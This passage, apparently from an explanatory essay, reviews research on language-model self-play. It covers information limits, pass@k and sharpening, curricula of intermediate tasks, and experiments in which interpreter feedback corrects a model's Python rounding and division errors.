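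- **Outside information enters.** The proposer should look for material that addresses the solver's current failures. Liu and colleagues think a fixed collection of documents will eventually run out of new things to teach.

Liu and colleagues concede much of the sceptical argument when they write that self-play without new data is "fundamentally bounded by finite information". They disagree with the sceptics mostly about how much a model can gain before it reaches that bound.

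In one of two small experiments with Absolute Zero's coding tasks, Liu and colleagues had three models write tasks and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks had much more than deduction or abduction tasks. As the solver got larger, the measured information rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest models memorised the data instead of finding patterns. If so, extra capacity can also reduce what a model learns from the same tasks.

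The other experiment followed a 3B model through nine iterations of self-play. The table shows the estimated learnable information in thousands of bits.

| Iteration | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
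| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that learnable information fluctuates while rewards rise, so rewards alone can't show whether a run is healthy. The solver's reward did rise for all three task types, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell from −0.15 to −0.46.

I doubt the fluctuations reflect the tasks. In each column, the values jump between two levels with almost nothing in between. The procedure trains a model for several passes over the data and takes the estimate from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. A tiny change in the data could make the procedure choose the next pass instead, which would produce a jump.

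Neither experiment tests the three conditions. A test would require adding one of them to a self-play system and checking whether the system improved for longer. Outside information has the most support from other work, since self-play with documents beat self-play without them in SPICE. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as diagnostic and note that epiplexity is too new to have been widely validated.

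### Many attempts at the same problem

A more direct way to look for new abilities is to compare a model before and after self-play, giving both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one problem is p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2%. Training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

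| Attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt but worse with 100, because it has nearly lost the ability to solve the harder problem. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training makes some solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

Chae and colleagues ran this test on the 3B and 7B Absolute Zero models, using two programming benchmarks and a mathematics competition. The self-play models did better than the original models with few attempts but worse with many. The original models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that self-play destroyed any abilities. But it gives no sign that self-play added solutions the original models couldn't find.

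Chae and colleagues also give a proof that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its starting model. In their account, each update multiplies the probability of an answer by some weight:

new probability of y = old probability of y × weight of y / total

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Proposed ways around this limit include training on another model's solutions, adding tools, and deliberately exploring answers that the model would not otherwise produce.

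The proof rarely applies in practice, because language models give almost every answer some probability above zero. Chae and colleagues extend it to very unlikely answers by limiting how much their total probability can grow in one step. But a limit of 10% per step would still allow about 190-million-fold growth over 200 steps. The proof also treats each question separately, whereas training a neural network on one question changes its answers to others, and self-play depends on that transfer.

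Pass@k can underestimate or overestimate what a model is able to solve. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time, so a run of failures doesn't prove that the problem is out of reach. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Answers in the competition Chae and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Programming problems with good tests are much harder to pass by luck.

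### Stepping stones to harder problems

Self-play did better in later tests in which the proposer worked toward problems that the solver couldn't yet do. Sundaram and colleagues report that, besides the gains within 32 attempts described earlier, training on SOAR's self-written questions roughly quadrupled single-attempt accuracy on the hard MATH problems and doubled it on HARP. The proposer could evidently write useful practice questions without being able to solve the hard problems itself.

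The improvement at 32 attempts is larger than what Chae and colleagues found for Absolute Zero, but it doesn't prove that the solutions were new. On MATH, the untrained model might well match the trained model's score at 32 attempts if it were given more, though it would need at least 80 per problem. SOAR also rewards the proposer for progress on real problems with known answers, so the training uses some outside information.

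*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a model that at first never succeeds at a graph-search task. Several improved training algorithms failed to help, including ones that gave more detailed rewards or encouraged variety. Adding easy versions of the task to the training data let the model work up to the hard ones. The researchers supplied the easy versions, but the result shows that training on solvable tasks can help a model learn to solve problems on which direct training makes no progress.

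A long problem may also be a chain of short ones. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) analyses a learner that breaks a long task into much shorter ones, trains on those, and combines what it has learned. Someone who can follow a ball hidden under one of three cups through ten swaps can follow it through a hundred by doing this ten times and remembering where the ball is after each set. Similarly, a model that fails at the longer task could learn to do it reliably without new facts.

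Self-Guided Self-Play proved theorems that ordinary training had missed. I think this and the other evidence suggest that undirected self-play mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while well-chosen intermediate tasks can help it solve more problems in a realistic number of attempts. No published test shows that the original model could never have solved those additional problems.

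### A person alone with a Python interpreter

In a thought experiment about the limits of systems like Absolute Zero, Wei and colleagues ask what a person could learn using only a Python interpreter. They answer that the person could learn every detail of Python, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software that doesn't follow from the language's rules.

| The person could work out | The person could not work out |
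|---|---|
| How Python rounds 54.5 | How a particular shop rounds sales tax |
| Which of two sorting methods takes fewer steps | How large the shop's order files usually are |
| Whether a function converts dates correctly | Which date format the shop's suppliers use |

The person could still work out an enormous amount by reasoning and experiment, including algorithms and mathematical results. What they can learn also depends on what comes with the interpreter. An installed library gives them outside information, because they can call its functions and read its code.

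Unlike this person, a language model has read a great deal of real code in pretraining, so the thought experiment is only about what self-play can add. Wei and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because they compared self-play in real repositories with training on human-written issues, not with self-play on an interpreter alone.

Chauhan and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Besides the planted misreadings described earlier, they studied two mistakes that Qwen3-4B-Base already made about Python. For example, the model often answered that 54.5 rounds to 55, but Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, which gives 54. The table shows how often each mistake appeared in two runs on questions designed to reveal it.

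| Training | Rounding halves | Dividing negative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% and 62% | 41% and 42% |
| Self-play with answers from the interpreter | 4% and 4% | 10% and 6% |
| Self-play on unrelated tasks | 37% and 56% | 33% and 39% |

The interpreter corrected both mistakes far more than practice on unrelated tasks did, which is clear evidence that not everything in the loop comes from the weights. When the model supplied its own unchecked answers instead, the rate of the rounding mistake rose to 67% in one run and fell to 42% in the other.

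However, the model didn't always learn the correct rule. Dividing −90 by 9 leaves a remainder of 0, but after training with interpreter-checked answers, models answered such questions with the divisor (here 9) in 29% to 38% of attempts, up from 10%. In the training tasks, the right correction had been to add the divisor to the remainder the model expected, and the model seems to have applied this too widely. Self-play on unrelated tasks also increased this error in one run, so the corrections may not be its only cause.

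In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) created facts that nobody could deduce by giving meaningless new names to 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library. The function for an average, for example, became `kocito`. The test problems are easy for anyone who knows the new names but impossible otherwise. Without the documentation, Qwen3-8B solved none of them.

Absolute Zero also scored zero. But Qwen3-8B did better when it wrote its own tasks and solutions with access to the documentation, then trained to imitate those solutions without it. It solved 22.5% of the problems that needed one function and 8.7% of those that needed several, compared with 39.6% and 11.6% when it trained the same way on curated tasks. Self-written tasks can therefore help a model learn facts from an outside source.

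Ordinary reinforcement learning also scored zero, even using attempts the model had made with the documentation, so Absolute Zero's score of zero doesn't by itself show that missing information was the problem. Yuan and colleagues traced the failure of ordinary reinforcement learning to two standard features of the training method. One limits how far each update can change the model, and the other makes below-average attempts less likely. Removing both raised the score on the single-function problems to 51.0%, and restoring either one brought it back to zero. Reinforcement learning helped once imitation had taught the model some of the function names, raising the score from 39.6% to 54.4%. It made the model better at using the functions it remembered but did little to correct the names it had learned wrongly.
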